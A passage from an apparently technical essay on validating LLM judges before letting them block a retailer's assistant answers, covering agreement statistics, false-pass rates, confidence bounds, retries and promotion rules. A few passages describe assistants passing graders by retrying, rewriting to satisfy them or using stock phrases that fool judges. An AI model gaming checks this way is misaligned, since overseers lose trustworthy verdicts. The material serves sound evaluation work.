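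The margin exists because human labels cost more, so experts, the most expensive annotators, get the largest one. This makes sense for a researcher with thousands of texts to label, but less so at a gate, where wrong verdicts harm customers and the most expensive experts often judge the most serious cases. Calderon and colleagues do say that the margin may reflect how harmful mistakes are, and that users can require more wins when the stakes are high. The retailer should choose a small margin and label more answers.

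In experiments with six language models, at least one model passed on nine of ten datasets. But the results depended on what the model had to judge, which a single overall verdict on the grader would have hidden. When rating images of skin lesions, every model tested passed on color features, such as the number of colors, but the models struggled with asymmetry and irregular borders.

The test also has a version of the pass-everything problem, as Calderon and colleagues acknowledge. In a dataset of news summaries, 89% of the majority scores for factual consistency were 5 out of 5, and a grader that always answered 5 would have passed the test because it would often tie with the humans. On the retailer's traffic, a grader that passes everything would lose to Ana on at most about 10 answers in 100, well within a margin of 0.2. Weighting each answer by the inverse of how common its majority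 label is fixes this. Each bad answer would then count nine times as much as a good one, so the bad answers would have the same total weight as the good ones, and the grader would lose on all the bad ones.

The original test requires the same people to label every answer, which is hard when experts work different shifts. Omar and colleagues, who include all three of the test's inventors, remove that requirement. Their version repeatedly draws a sample of answers with three human labels each, replaces one label per answer with the grader's, and measures agreement before and after. The grader passes if the results clearly show that the swap raises disagreement by less than 10%. If human agreement is 0.60, disagreement is 0.40, so agreement must fall by less than 0.04. About 100 answers are often enough.

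Researchers tested 18 models on 20 datasets. With the default prompt, the models passed the test in 71 of 201 pairings of model and dataset. That rose to 95 with each model's best prompt. One dataset of simple images had known correct labels, so the researchers could use it to check the test itself. Eight of the nine combinations of model and prompt that were at least as accurate as the average human passed, and none of the 36 less accurate combinations did. This is encouraging, but judging whether a support answer is helpful is harder than saying what a photograph shows.

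Both tests measure whether a grader could replace one member of a panel. On a panel of three, the two experts can outvote the grader when it is wrong. A grader that blocks outputs usually decides alone, so passing either test is weaker evidence that it is ready for that role than it may seem.

### OpenAI's GDPval grader

OpenAI has published a laboratory comparison of this kind. *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) is a benchmark built from the work of 44 occupations. Experts compare a model's work with a professional's without being told which is which. Each comparison took more than an hour on average for the 220 tasks OpenAI released, so the team built an automated grader, based on GPT-5, to make the same comparisons.

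A preference for the model's work scores 1, a preference for the human's scores 0 and a tie scores 0.5. Agreement on one comparison is 1 minus the difference between two judges' scores, so a tie and a clear preference count as 0.5 agreement. Average agreement was 65.7% between the grader and experts, and 70.8% between one expert and another.

The gap of about five points is larger than it looks, because a grader that called every comparison a tie would score at least 50%. The experts scored 20.8 points above 50% and the grader 15.7, about three quarters as much. Patwardhan and colleagues didn't report kappa because they considered it less applicable to ordered scores such as theirs. Weighted kappa handles ordered scores, though, and would have made the comparison clearer.

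The grader's agreement with experts was also below average for the output of capable OpenAI models, which fits earlier evidence that language models often favor their own responses. The agreement figures leave out 12 of the 220 tasks, which the grader couldn't assess reliably, for instance because they needed internet access or software it couldn't run.

Given these numbers, OpenAI was right to limit the grader's role. It offered the grader to the public as an experimental service, continued to recommend comparison by human experts, and said it didn't consider the grader a full substitute for them.

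### From agreement to a gate

There is a reasonable argument for letting a grader block outputs once it agrees with experts as closely as they agree with each other. Companies already let individual experts make these decisions, so replacing an expert with the grader should leave the decisions about as good, and will make them faster and cheaper.

Agreement measures reliability, which is whether different raters give the same verdict, but a gate also needs validity, which is whether the verdict is right. Khan's *How Do You Grade the Graders?* illustrates the difference with a project that hired three people to transcribe and translate calls to a health hotline in Mozambique. If all three misheard the same muffled word, they would agree perfectly and the record would be wrong. The retailer has the same problem if its experts all learned an old refund policy that allowed sixty days. They and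 a grader built on their rubric would all pass the sixty-day answer, and kappa could be 1. Omar and colleagues acknowledge that a bias shared by humans and a language model limits every test that relies on human labels.

In each batch of 30 recordings, Khan's team included three that trusted people, such as doctors, had already annotated, and its annotators couldn't tell which ones. Those annotators were human, but the retailer can do the same with the known bad answers it plants during the shadow run. If it takes the correct answers from the current policy document and gives the planted answers to the experts too, it can catch mistakes that the experts share with the grader. This works well for dates and amounts of money, but there is no document to consult for tone, so the grader and experts can only be compared with another person's opinion.

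Average agreement can also be high when agreement is low for a small group. Suppose 900 of the retailer's 1,000 sampled answers are in English and 100 are in Spanish, and the grader agrees with experts on 95% of the English answers and 60% of the Spanish ones. Overall agreement is 91.5%, so someone who checks only that figure could miss the problem in Spanish. Disagreements between groups of experts cause a similar problem. In simulations by Omar and colleagues, a grader that followed the larger of two groups of annotators passed at high rates, though it didn't represent the smaller group's views.

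The retailer can calculate agreement separately for each language, product and type of question, and let the grader block only where agreement is high. Omar and colleagues likewise suggest running their test within each group. This is expensive because every group needs its own sample of perhaps 100 answers, with several expert labels each. Calderon and colleagues regard handling hundreds of separate settings as an unsolved problem. A company that can't afford to test a group can still prevent the grader from blocking answers in that group.

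Finally, an expert may approve an output that doesn't help the people who receive it. Spotify's *Better Experiments with LLM Evals* distinguishes verification (checking that an output meets a quality standard) from validation (finding out whether real users respond as hoped). LLM judges can verify outputs, but validation takes an experiment. Spotify's teams roll back about 42% of launched experiments to prevent harm to secondary measures such as session length or crash rates, and Spotify says no offline evaluation had flagged those problems. The figure covers product changes in general, so it isn't an error rate for LLM judges, but it shows how often changes that looked good enough to launch had effects nobody had predicted.

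To address this, Spotify runs the judge on A/B test data and checks whether the version it scored higher also did better with users. If not, the team adjusts the judge. The retailer could do this for helpfulness by checking whether customers who received high-scoring answers were less likely to write in again about the same problem. User outcomes would be a bad standard for refund periods, because a customer wrongly told that she has sixty days to return a coat, instead of thirty, will probably be happier with the answer until she tries to return it.

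## How many bad outputs a grader lets through

Suppose the retailer runs two candidate graders, A and B, on the same 1,000 answers, of which experts labelled 900 good and 100 bad. Grader A passes 880 of the good answers and 60 of the bad ones. Grader B passes 820 good answers and 5 bad ones. A agrees with the experts on 92% of the answers and B on 91.5%, so a team that chose by agreement would pick A, even though it would let through twelve times as many bad answers.

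The false-pass rate, the share of bad answers that a grader passes, shows the difference:

| | No gate | Grader A | Grader B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good answers released | 900 | 880 | 820 |
| Bad answers released | 100 | 60 | 5 |
| Good answers blocked | 0 | 20 | 80 |
| Bad answers blocked | 0 | 40 | 95 |
| Agreement rate | – | 92% | 91.5% |
| False-pass rate | – | 60% | 5% |
| Share of released answers that are bad | 10% | 6.4% | 0.6% |

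Cohen's kappa is higher for B (0.65) than for A (0.46), but a reader can't tell from those two numbers alone that A passes most of the bad answers.

Grader B is strict, and nearly half of the 175 answers it blocks are good. Compared with A, it stops 55 more bad answers and blocks 60 more good ones. B is therefore the better gate if releasing a bad answer does at least 1.1 times as much harm as blocking a good one. That is probably true for refunds if a support agent can take over when B blocks an answer. If no agent is available, each good answer it blocks leaves a customer without help, and the choice between A and B is closer.

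### The share of passed answers that are bad

The last row of the table has the same numerator as the false-pass rate, but its denominator is all the passed answers instead of all the bad ones. It depends on how often the assistant makes mistakes as well as on the grader:

share of passed answers that are bad = (1 − g)f / (gt + (1 − g)f)

Here g is the share of all answers that are good, t is the share of good answers that the grader passes, and f is the false-pass rate. *Mining or Synthesis?* (2026), a paper on training language models in mathematics, derives the case where the checker passes every correct solution (t = 1). It shows that the share of passing solutions that are bad rises as the model writing them gets weaker.

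If the retailer improved its assistant until only 1% of answers were bad, the share of bad answers among those Grader A released would fall to 0.6%, as low as Grader B's in the table. A would still pass 60% of the bad answers. If a fault in the help pages then made half the answers bad, 38% of the answers A released would be bad, compared with 5% for B. The share describes what customers receive now, whereas the false-pass rate indicates how well the gate would protect them if the assistant got worse.

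Papers don't always make clear whether they are reporting the share of approvals that are wrong or the share of bad outputs that are approved (the false-pass rate). *Vibe Building* (2026) tests an LLM judge in a system that designs building structures. The judge saw the brief and the design parameters but no simulator results. It approved 49% of the designs, and 58% of those approvals were wrong. The paper calls these wrong approvals "false positives" and reports them as a share of all approvals. *Noisy but Valid* (2026), on statistical tests that use imperfect judges, instead calculates the false-positive rate as a share of the outputs that humans labeled negative. The 58% in *Vibe Building* can't be converted into a false-pass rate without the number of bad designs the judge rejected.

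### LLM judges lean towards passing

Many LLM judges resemble Grader A. In *Beyond Consensus*, Jain, Ahmed and colleagues (2025) used 14 language models to judge feedback on 366 faulty Python programs written by high-school students. Language models also wrote the feedback, and human experts labelled all the items from six of them. About 7.5% of the labelled items were invalid. Most judges passed more than 96% of the valid items but typically caught fewer than 25% of the invalid ones, so their false-pass rate was typically above 75%.

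A judge with those two rates would agree with the experts on about 91% of the items, while a program that passed every item would agree on 92.5%. Gemini 2.5 Pro caught 53.5% of the invalid items but passed only 83.8% of the valid ones. On the same mix of valid and invalid items, it would agree with the experts on about 82%, so ranking by agreement would place it below the program that passed every item.

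Combining the judges still let most of the bad feedback through. A majority vote caught only 19.2% of the invalid items, because the lenient judges outvoted the others. Jain and colleagues then tried a minority veto, which fails an item if at least four of the 14 judges fail it. The veto caught 30.9% of the invalid items, letting 69% through, and passed 95.5% of the valid ones.

Letting any single judge veto an output would be stricter, but roughly 26% of the invalid items would still pass because all 14 judges missed them. It would also block about 42% of the valid items, since only about 58% were recognised by all 14. If the judges' errors were independent and each judge passed 75% of invalid items, all 14 would pass the same invalid item only 1.8% of the time, so they evidently tend to miss the same ones. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of research on unreliable verifiers, similarly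 reports that nine leading models used as judges provide about as much independent information as two votes.

The paper also reports a maximum error of 2.8% for the minority veto. This is the largest gap between the estimated and true share of valid items for any of the six models that wrote feedback, not a false-pass rate. On the average mix, the veto wrongly passes about 5.2% of all items and wrongly fails about 4.2%, so the errors almost cancel out in the estimated share. Jain and colleagues reduced the gap to 1.2% with a statistical model that estimates each judge's bias from human labels. This could help the retailer compare two versions of its assistant at a release gate, but it wouldn't help at an answer gate, because a corrected average doesn't identify which answers are bad.

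### Unanimous juries

*Vibe Coding on Trial* (Ullah and Serwadda, 2026) tested unanimous approval on queries written in SQL, a database language. Six open models each wrote one query for each of 82 requests, then judged all 492 queries, both alone and in every possible jury. A query was correct if it returned the same results as a human-written one on ten test databases, so the reference labels didn't depend on anyone's opinion.

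Some single judges accepted nearly all the correct queries but also more than 60% of the wrong ones. The best juries of two or three did slightly better, accepting less than about 60% of the wrong queries while rejecting few correct ones. Juries of four or five accepted few wrong queries but rejected more correct ones. In practice, a person would have to review those rejected queries, so a large jury saves less of a company's reviewers' time.

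The study ranks judges by Youden's J, the share of good outputs accepted minus the share of bad outputs accepted. J is 0.38 for Grader A and 0.86 for Grader B. The best single SQL judges scored just under 0.4, and one of them, OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, scored above 0.8 when it judged only the queries written by Code Llama 34B. Code Llama scored about 0 on its own queries. Ullah and Serwadda conclude that a team should measure its judges on output from the model it uses. Their figures for individual models may be unreliable, though, because five of the six models wrote correct queries for almost every request, which left few wrong queries for measuring a false-pass rate.

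### How general the leniency is

The same tendency appears in other tasks. In *OSReward* (2026), judges decided whether an AI agent had completed a task on a computer. Wrong acceptances outnumbered wrong rejections by three to one overall and by about two to one among the strongest judges. Every judge's most common error was accepting an unfinished task. In *ChartJudgeBench* (2026), one judge accepted 98.1% of the good charts but rejected only 9.4% of the bad ones. In *Verification Mirage* (2026), models checked their own answers to questions about medical images, and the odds of a checking error were 56 times higher when the answer was wrong.

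*OSReward*, however, identifies a smaller group of strict judges, including GPT-5.2, that catch more failures but reject more successes. *Checking the Checkers* cites a mathematics grader that accepted only 2.0% of wrong answers but rejected 39.2% of correct ones. Researchers had created those wrong answers by corrupting correct ones, so the grader may do worse on mistakes a model makes by itself. The judges in *Beyond Consensus* date from 2025 or earlier, so current models may be better. The retailer has good reason to suspect its judge is lenient, but it needs its own labels to measure how lenient.

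### Sampling the answers that passed

Experts who read only the answers Grader A failed would never see the 60 bad answers it passed. Adding a second grader and reviewing the disagreements would help only where the two made different mistakes. In the study by Jain and colleagues, even a review of every disagreement among 14 judges would have missed a quarter of the invalid items, because no judge had flagged them.

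Zhang, Wang and Lei (2026), in *Catching One in Five*, describe an extreme case involving an agent that takes orders for food and drink brands. They generated 100 test conversations with the deployed agent, and its gate flagged none of them. Human reviewers read every conversation and confirmed 23 distinct defects, all of which a team would have missed if it reviewed only flagged conversations.

The agent's LLM judge wrote notes about suspected bugs in 125 of 220 conversations, but the gate didn't use the judge's notes or scores. It failed a conversation only if the agent crashed, gave no response or broke a fixed rule. The retailer should therefore calculate its false-pass rate from the verdict that would control the release, because a judge's comments may look perceptive even when the gate lets everything through.

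Reviewing suspicious passes is better than reviewing only fails, but it still misses some undeserved passes. In *OmniStepBench*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) used fixed rules to look for undeserved positive scores in 4,096 gradings that involved an LLM judge. The rules picked out 182, and a second judge found 143 of them unsupported by the evidence. In some, the first judge had read the reference answer in its own rubric and credited the agent with it. The 143 are a minimum, since the second judge examined only the scores that the rules picked out. Liu and colleagues also had experts score a separate sample of 100, drawn from all 4,096. This two-step audit halved the average difference between the judge's scores and the experts', from 0.098 to 0.049 on a scale from 0 to 1. The remaining difference suggests that the audit missed some errors.

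As with kappa, extra fails in the sample distort the false-pass rate unless the retailer corrects for them. Suppose Grader A passes 9,400 of 10,000 answers and fails 600. Experts label 300 of the fails and find 200 bad answers, which implies 400 bad answers among all the fails. They label 470 of the passes and find 30 bad answers, which implies 600 among all the passes. The estimated false-pass rate is 600 / (600 + 400), or 60%. Without the correction, the retailer would calculate 30 / (30 + 200), or 13%.

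### An upper bound when no bad answer gets through

A good grader might pass none of the bad answers in the sample, which gives a measured false-pass rate of 0%. If the sample has only three bad answers, that is weak evidence that the true rate is low, so we also need to estimate how high it could be.

Call the true false-pass rate p. The chance that the grader catches one bad answer is 1 − p, so the chance that it catches n independent ones is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which a perfect record would happen only 5% of the time:

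(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

For large n, this bound is close to 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. With 10 bad answers and no false passes, the bound is 26%, and with 100 it is 3%. The same rule of thumb gives an upper bound on how often Wu's grader might raise false alarms.

Suppose, for example, that the retailer wants to be 95% confident that the false-pass rate is below 5%. If the grader catches every bad answer in the sample, the sample must contain at least 59 of them, because 59 is the smallest whole number n for which 0.95ⁿ is at most 0.05. If 1% of answers are bad, experts must label about 5,900 random answers to find 59 bad ones on average, and about 7,200 to have a 95% chance of finding at least 59. These numbers rise quickly if the grader passes any of the bad answers.

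| False passes in the sample | Bad answers needed for a bound below 5% | Random labels if 10% are bad | Random labels if 1% are bad |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 59 | 590 | 5,900 |
| 1 | 93 | 930 | 9,300 |
| 2 | 124 | 1,240 | 12,400 |

Grader B passed 5 of 100 bad answers, a rate of 5%, but the upper bound on its true rate is about 10%. The retailer would therefore be wrong to claim that B lets through at most one bad answer in twenty.

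A common mistake is to use the total number of labels as n. If 59 randomly chosen passes all turn out to be good, the retailer can be 95% confident that less than 5% of passed answers are bad, but it has learned almost nothing about the false-pass rate. When 1% of answers are bad, even a grader that passes everything has a 55% chance of producing a sample of 59 passes with no bad answers.

The bound also assumes that the experts' labels are right. Yan warns in *Product Evals in Three Simple Steps*, a practitioner's guide, that annotators can miss as many as half the defects when they tire after hundreds of samples. If the experts overlook the same bad answers as the grader, those answers will count as correct passes and the bound will be too low. Near-duplicates can also make the bound too low, because 59 wrong answers about coat returns may amount to one test repeated 59 times.

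### Planted and synthetic failures

Few teams will label 5,900 answers to find 59 bad ones. Planting 59 known bad answers in the shadow run is far less work. Yan recommends collecting 50 to 100 failures in a set of at least 200 labelled samples. This is one author's rule of thumb, but 59 falls within that range. If the grader catches every failure, the upper bound on the share of bad outputs it lets through is 5.8% with 50 failures and 3.0% with 100.

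However, the bound applies only to failures like those in the set. If the retailer plants 59 answers with wrong dates and the grader catches them all, the retailer has good evidence that the grader catches wrong dates. Suppose wrong dates make up 30% of the assistant's real mistakes, and the other 70% are omitted exceptions, such as the rule that sale items can't be returned. If the grader misses every omission, its false-pass rate on live traffic would be at least 70%.

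Asking a strong model to invent defects doesn't solve this. Yan finds that such defects tend to be too exaggerated or too subtle, and that a judge adjusted to catch them may miss the messier problems that affect users. He prefers to have smaller, less capable models attempt the task, because they make natural mistakes, such as losing track of a long document or reasoning poorly. The retailer could use an early version of its assistant. But the SQL study found that a judge's performance depends on which model wrote the output, so a grader that catches a weak model's mistakes may still miss a stronger model's.

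Yan also suggests running the judge on unlabelled outputs and sending the likely failures to annotators first. This finds bad answers quickly, but they are the ones the judge already flags, so a false-pass rate calculated from them alone would be much too low. They are better used to improve the rubric, while the rate is estimated from a random sample of live answers.

When the random sample reveals a new type of mistake, the retailer can add examples of it to the planted set. A bound from that set should still come with a description of what the set contained.

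### Retries at a live gate

In the shadow run, the assistant answered each question once. When the grader can block answers, the software may have the assistant retry after a failed answer until one passes. Retrying can increase the number of bad answers released even if the grader, the assistant and the customers' questions stay the same.

If the assistant always gets a question wrong and Grader B has a 5% chance of passing each wrong answer, the chance that Grader B blocks ten independent attempts in a row is 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%. There is therefore about a 40% chance that at least one of the ten gets through.

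Suppose the assistant would always get the same 100 of the original 1,000 questions wrong and the other 900 right. Allowing ten attempts at each question with Grader B would then release about 40 bad answers instead of 5. It would also release nearly all the good ones, so the retailer would see fewer blocked answers and might think the gate was working better. With Grader A, practically all 100 bad answers would get out, because the chance of A blocking all ten attempts at a question is about one in ten thousand.

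Retries do less damage when mistakes are random. If every question has the same 10% chance of a bad answer on each attempt, only 0.6% of the answers that Grader B releases are bad, however many attempts the system makes. Real questions vary in difficulty, so the share of released answers that are bad rises with each round. *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (2024) examines models that write programs until one passes a set of tests. Wrong programs that passed became more common with more attempts, because the models solved the easy tasks within a few tries, leaving only the hard ones.

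The 40% figure assumes that the grader's chance of passing a bad answer is independent on each attempt. If the assistant repeats the same wrong answer and the grader always treats it the same way, ten attempts are no riskier than one. But if the assistant sees the grader's reasons and rewrites its answer to satisfy them, the chance of a false pass may rise with each attempt. The grader may also become more lenient if it sees the earlier rounds. *Prior Audit-Repair Context Shifts LLM Verifier Thresholds Toward Leniency* (2026) reports that the share of errors three models caught fell by 0.3 to 1.6 percentage points after they had seen an earlier round of checking and repair. Their false alarms fell by more, so they improved overall, but a gate designed to stop bad answers would let slightly more of them through.

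*Verification and Self-Improvement in Agentic AI* (2026) distinguishes grading the same answer repeatedly from generating new answers. A majority vote over several checks can cancel out the grader's random errors, but it makes consistent errors worse. In a hypothetical example from *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (2026), 60% of wrong answers each have a 75% chance of passing a check, and the rest have a 5% chance. A single check passes 47% of the wrong answers. A majority vote over many checks passes 60%, because the answers with a 75% chance now pass every time.

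A team can also weaken a gate by adjusting its assistant to pass more often. *Checking the Checkers* reports that single symbols or stock opening phrases raised the average false-pass rate to 80.6% for one Llama model and 6.0% for OpenAI's o1. An assistant trained on the grader's verdicts could find such a weakness by accident, and the shadow run wouldn't have revealed it if the earlier assistant never used those symbols or phrases.

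The retailer can test retries before it lets the grader block answers. Whenever the shadow grader fails an answer, the software generates and grades further attempts in the background, while the customer still receives the original. Experts then label the attempts that would have gone out, and the retailer calculates a false-pass rate per question instead of per attempt. If that rate is too high, the retailer can send a question to a support agent after the first fail. The test doesn't cover retries by customers, who may reword a question when the grader blocks the answer.

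## Rules for promoting a grader and for withdrawing it

By the end of its shadow run, the retailer can estimate how often each grader agrees with the experts and how many bad answers it passes. A promotion rule turns those estimates into a decision. The dual rule sets a limit on each:

promote the grader only if L > a and U < m

Here L is the lower 95% confidence bound on the agreement rate, and a is the lowest agreement rate the retailer will accept. U is the upper 95% confidence bound on the false-pass rate, and m is the highest false-pass rate it will accept. The retailer chooses a and m before reading any shadow data. Wu also chose three criteria beforehand, but none of them limited false passes.

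Using bounds instead of the measured rates means the retailer promotes a grader only on strong evidence that it meets both limits. A grader that breaches either limit has at most a 5% chance of promotion, because it would have to pass the test for that limit by luck. The retailer therefore needs no correction for running two tests, though it would need one if it kept revising the rubric and retesting until a version passed.

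### Why neither condition is enough alone

Let b be the share of answers that are bad, f the false-pass rate and s the share of good answers that the grader fails. Then:

agreement rate = 1 − bf − (1 − b)s

When few answers are bad, the false-pass rate barely affects agreement, so a grader that passes everything has a high agreement rate. The false-pass limit has the opposite weakness, because a grader that fails everything meets it with a false-pass rate of 0%, even though no customer gets an answer. If 10% of answers are bad, that grader's agreement rate is 10%.

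Once the false-pass rate is low, the agreement floor mostly limits false fails. With a floor of 89% and 10% of answers bad, the grader can wrongly fail at most about 12% of the good ones. The retailer could limit s directly, and that limit would mean the same thing even if the share of bad answers changed. But the agreement floor is easier to derive from costs because it caps the total number of errors.

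### Deriving the thresholds from costs

Suppose a false pass costs the retailer $40 more than handing the question to a support agent, and a false fail wastes $4 of an agent's time. The retailer decides that the grader's errors may cost up to $800 per 1,000 answers, half for each kind. This allows 10 false passes and 100 false fails. If 100 of the 1,000 answers are bad, the grader may pass 10% of them, so m is 10%. The 110 errors leave 890 correct grades, so a is 89%.

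In general, if the retailer will spend an average of Kp per answer on false passes and Kf on false fails, and one error of each kind costs Cp or Cf:

m = Kp / (b × Cp)

a = 1 − Kp/Cp − Kf/Cf

A grader within both limits can't exceed the budget as long as a false pass costs at least as much as a false fail. In the example, the agreement floor allows at most 110 errors, and the false-pass limit allows at most 10 of those to be false passes. The worst case is therefore 10 false passes at $40 each and 100 false fails at $4 each, for a total of $800.

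Grader A, which passed 60 of 100 bad answers, has a lower bound on agreement of about 90%, which meets the floor, but the upper bound on its false-pass rate is 68%, far over the limit. Grader B, which passed 5 of the 100, also has a lower bound on agreement of about 90%, but the upper bound on its false-pass rate is 10.2%, just over the limit. With the same error rates in a sample twice as large, B's upper bound would be about 8% and the retailer could promote it.

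The answer changes with the share of bad answers:

| Cost of errors per 1,000 answers | 10% of answers bad | 1% of answers bad |
|---|---|---|
| No gate | $4,000 | $400 |
| Grader A (lenient) | $2,480 | $328 |
| Grader B (strict) | $520 | $372 |

When 1% of answers are bad, B prevents nearly all the harm but blocks 88 good answers, which makes A the cheaper grader. The original $400 allowance for false passes would then cover every bad answer, so the retailer would have to set a new budget. If the share of bad answers instead rose to 20%, the same allowance would require a false-pass rate of 5%. The retailer should therefore review its thresholds whenever the assistant gets much better or worse.

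The cost of a false fail depends on what happens after the verdict. Four dollars is plausible if an agent takes over. If the software rewrites failed answers automatically, it may turn a good answer into a bad one. *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (2026) warns that systems that revise their output based on unreliable fail verdicts can end up worse than systems that do nothing.

Some harms can't sensibly be given a monetary value, so if an answer could lead a customer to hurt herself, the retailer should set m separately for that type of answer, without weighing it against agents' time.

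### What published guides recommend

The dual rule isn't an industry standard. Published guides and tools contain parts of it, with different numbers:

| Source | Agreement or false fails | False passes | Basis for the numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
| eval-harness | Agreement of at least 80% by default | Reported, but no limit | None given |
| Commey | Correlation above 0.7, as an example | No limit | A starting point, for each team to recalibrate |
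| AI Eval | Judge passes at least 90% of good answers | Judge fails at least 90% of bad answers | Advice from two practitioners |
| Chrome for Developers | Target set by the team | None allowed for toxicity | The cost of each mistake |
| GitHub | As few false alarms as possible | Limit set in advance, value unpublished | Security risk |
| FeatBit | Agreement checked for each criterion, no number | No severe false pass in the sample | Each team sets its own |

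Of the six sources, only Commey and eval-harness, a testing package for PHP applications, require nothing beyond agreement or correlation. None of the six gives evidence that harm rises when a grader falls below the required threshold, and the 0.70 floor in essay scoring also lacks such evidence.

The default of 80% in eval-harness would be useless on the retailer's ordinary traffic, where a grader that passes everything scores 90%. Splitting test cases about evenly between good and bad, as the package recommends, helps, but a grader could still reach 80% while passing every good answer and 40% of the bad ones. Another page of the eval-harness documentation advises users to check whether the disagreements behind an 85% agreement rate are false passes or false fails.

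AI Eval's *Trusting your judges*, the documentation for a tool that evaluates Drupal websites, comes closest to a dual rule. The tool trusts a judge that passes at least 90% of the answers people passed and fails at least 90% of those people failed. It requires at least ten answers of each kind. The documentation credits the 90% threshold to Hamel Husain and Shreya Shankar, who advise on evaluating language models.

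Ten bad answers is a very small sample, because the rule uses the measured rates without confidence bounds. A judge that catches nine of the ten can become trusted, although the upper bound on its false-pass rate is 39%. A judge with a true false-pass rate of 30% would have a 15% chance of meeting this half of the rule. The same tool is stricter when it tests whether a judge can rank two answers correctly. That test uses a lower confidence bound and by default requires 25 correct rankings in a row. Even catching all ten bad answers would not meet that standard.

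Chrome for Developers weighs each type of mistake by its consequences. For toxic slogans, it aims to catch every bad output and accepts more false fails, because these only cause a short delay or a human review. For a slogan's fit with the brand, it treats the two mistakes as equally serious. However, the judge's final test has only 15 to 20 fresh examples. If five of them are toxic and the judge catches all five, the upper bound on its false-pass rate is still 45%.

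*How to evaluate LLMs before production* describes how GitHub tested a language model that filters out false alarms when it scans code for passwords and keys published by mistake. The team set a limit on how many real secrets the filter could wrongly discard, then chose the version that removed the most false alarms within that limit. On the offline test set, the filter cut false alarms by 95%. This approach suits a team that is comparing several graders, while fixed thresholds are better for deciding whether to use a single grader.

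*How to Use a Judge Model to Evaluate AI Outputs Before Rollout*, a guide from the release-control software company FeatBit, rejects universal thresholds and tells teams to write their release rule before they see "a flattering dashboard". Its example rule governs the release of a new AI feature and uses the judge's scores as one input, but the retailer could also write its own rule for the judge before seeing the results.

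Some research does use confidence bounds. *Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain* (2026) lets a judge abstain when it is uncertain, and keeps the judge's error rate on the remaining cases below a chosen level with a stated confidence. That error rate counts false passes and false fails together, so the guarantee resembles the agreement condition. If few of the answers a judge decides on are bad, it could pass most of those and still meet the guarantee.

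### MagicSchool's paired rule

MagicSchool, whose AI products millions of teachers use, has published a more detailed account of a paired rule in use. *When Evaluators Cry Wolf* (Rohlfs, Vergara Bosse et al., 2026) describes how the company recalibrated 21 LLM judges, which it calls evaluators. Each looks for a single kind of failure, such as mishandling a student in crisis, stating a false fact or breaking off mid-text. A fail verdict puts the output in a queue for analysts, who may then change the product. These graders don't block anything that teachers or students see, and a separate system handles live moderation.

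The queue had filled up with false fails. Over six months, the graders produced 140,000 fail verdicts in 2.5 million evaluations. A second language model re-examined the fails and confirmed only 6% of them. False alarms like these are hard to avoid when real failures are rare. If one output in 1,000 is bad, a grader that catches every bad output and wrongly fails 1% of the good ones will raise about ten false alarms for each real failure.

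The team combined three changes differently for each grader. It chose the judge model that worked best for the particular failure. It made the rubrics more lenient, for example by telling the judge to pass anything that was a matter of opinion, or to fail a response only if the fault ran throughout. It also ran the same judge up to five times on each output, stopping at the first pass to keep the cost down, and put the output in the main queue only if it failed every run.

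The team used two synthetic test sets to choose between versions of a grader. A benchmark of 2,482 difficult but mostly acceptable cases measured how often the grader raised a flag. A second set of 570 severe failures, divided among the 21 graders, measured whether each grader still caught the failures assigned to it. The four graders for critical failures had to catch all of their severe cases, and the others had to catch a share that the team judged adequate. Among the versions that met these requirements and had a consistent rubric, the team preferred the one with the fewest flags on the benchmark, then the cheapest, then the one with the smallest rubric change.

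| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Flags on the benchmark | 4,002 | 88 |
| Flags that were right | 24 | 43 |
| Precision (share of flags that were right) | 0.6% | 48.9% |
| Severe failures caught, lowest of the 21 graders | 73.3% | 100% |

False flags fell from 3,978 to 45. The typical grader now flagged one of the 2,482 benchmark cases. The grader for shallow answers had previously flagged more than half of them.

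The rule has the same structure as the dual rule but uses flag volume instead of agreement. Because most benchmark cases were acceptable, most flags were false fails, so fewer flags meant higher agreement. The benchmark can't show how many bad outputs a grader passed, since nobody labelled the cases that no grader flagged. The new versions produced 19 more correct flags on the same cases, so the old versions evidently missed some bad outputs, unless the difference comes from how the team checked the flags. The team reviewed all 88 later flags by hand but used fixed rules for part of the earlier 4,002, so the two precision figures aren't strictly comparable.

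The paper is also inconsistent about one grader. The main text counts all 20 flags for incomplete answers as false, but a note in the appendix counts them as correct. The main text must be right, because if those 20 were correct, adding them to the 30 confirmed flags for malformed and truncated text would exceed the total of 43 confirmed flags.

In the study by Rohlfs and colleagues, people confirmed that each severe case was a real failure and checked the flags, but no experts independently labelled a sample of ordinary outputs to compare with the graders' verdicts, which is the usual way to validate a grader. The study therefore has no agreement rate and no false-pass rate for live traffic. The team also chose each grader's final version using the same benchmark it reports results on, so the low flag rates may not carry over to new cases.

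The repeated runs make the graders more lenient, whereas unanimous approval made the SQL juries stricter. If a single run caught 90% of bad outputs and the runs were independent, all five would fail the same bad output only 59% of the time. Repeated runs of one model are unlikely to be independent, so the real loss is probably smaller. Rohlfs and colleagues consider the trade acceptable for an analysts' queue but inappropriate for front-line moderation. The retailer shouldn't use this method at an answer gate.

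### Twelve catches out of twelve

The smallest set of severe failures for any one grader had 12 cases. The grader caught all of them, and Rohlfs and colleagues report a 95% lower bound of 73.5% on its true capture rate. A grader that catches 73.5% of such failures would catch 12 in a row with probability 0.735¹², or about 2.5%.

This is the zero-failure bound again, except that the 73.5% comes from a two-sided interval, which leaves 2.5% at each end. Putting all 5% at one end gives 78%. Under either bound, the grader might be missing more than one in five severe failures.

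The largest set, for student safety, had 79 cases, and its lower bound is 95.4%. With the two-sided method, a grader needs at least 72 catches without a miss to show a capture rate of at least 95%. Pooling all 570 cases would give a lower bound of 99.4%, but that bound would apply to the average for the whole suite, and the grader with 12 cases could still be much worse.

Even these bounds are probably too generous. They hold only if the cases are a fresh sample, but the team had already used its cases to reject versions of the critical graders that missed any of them. The bounds also cover only blatant failures, because the team had removed every borderline case. Requiring 100% is a sensible minimum, since a grader that misses a blatant failure shouldn't be promoted. Before letting a grader block outputs, the retailer would also need a bound measured on ordinary bad answers.

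### When the judge changes

A promotion applies only to the version of the grader that the retailer tested. At MagicSchool, a vendor upgraded the model behind the factual-accuracy grader, and the pass rate fell from 97% to 11% in a day. The products hadn't become less accurate, but the team needed time to confirm that. The grader fed a queue, so the upgrade wasted analysts' time. If the grader had been gating answers, it would have blocked 89% of them instead of 3%.

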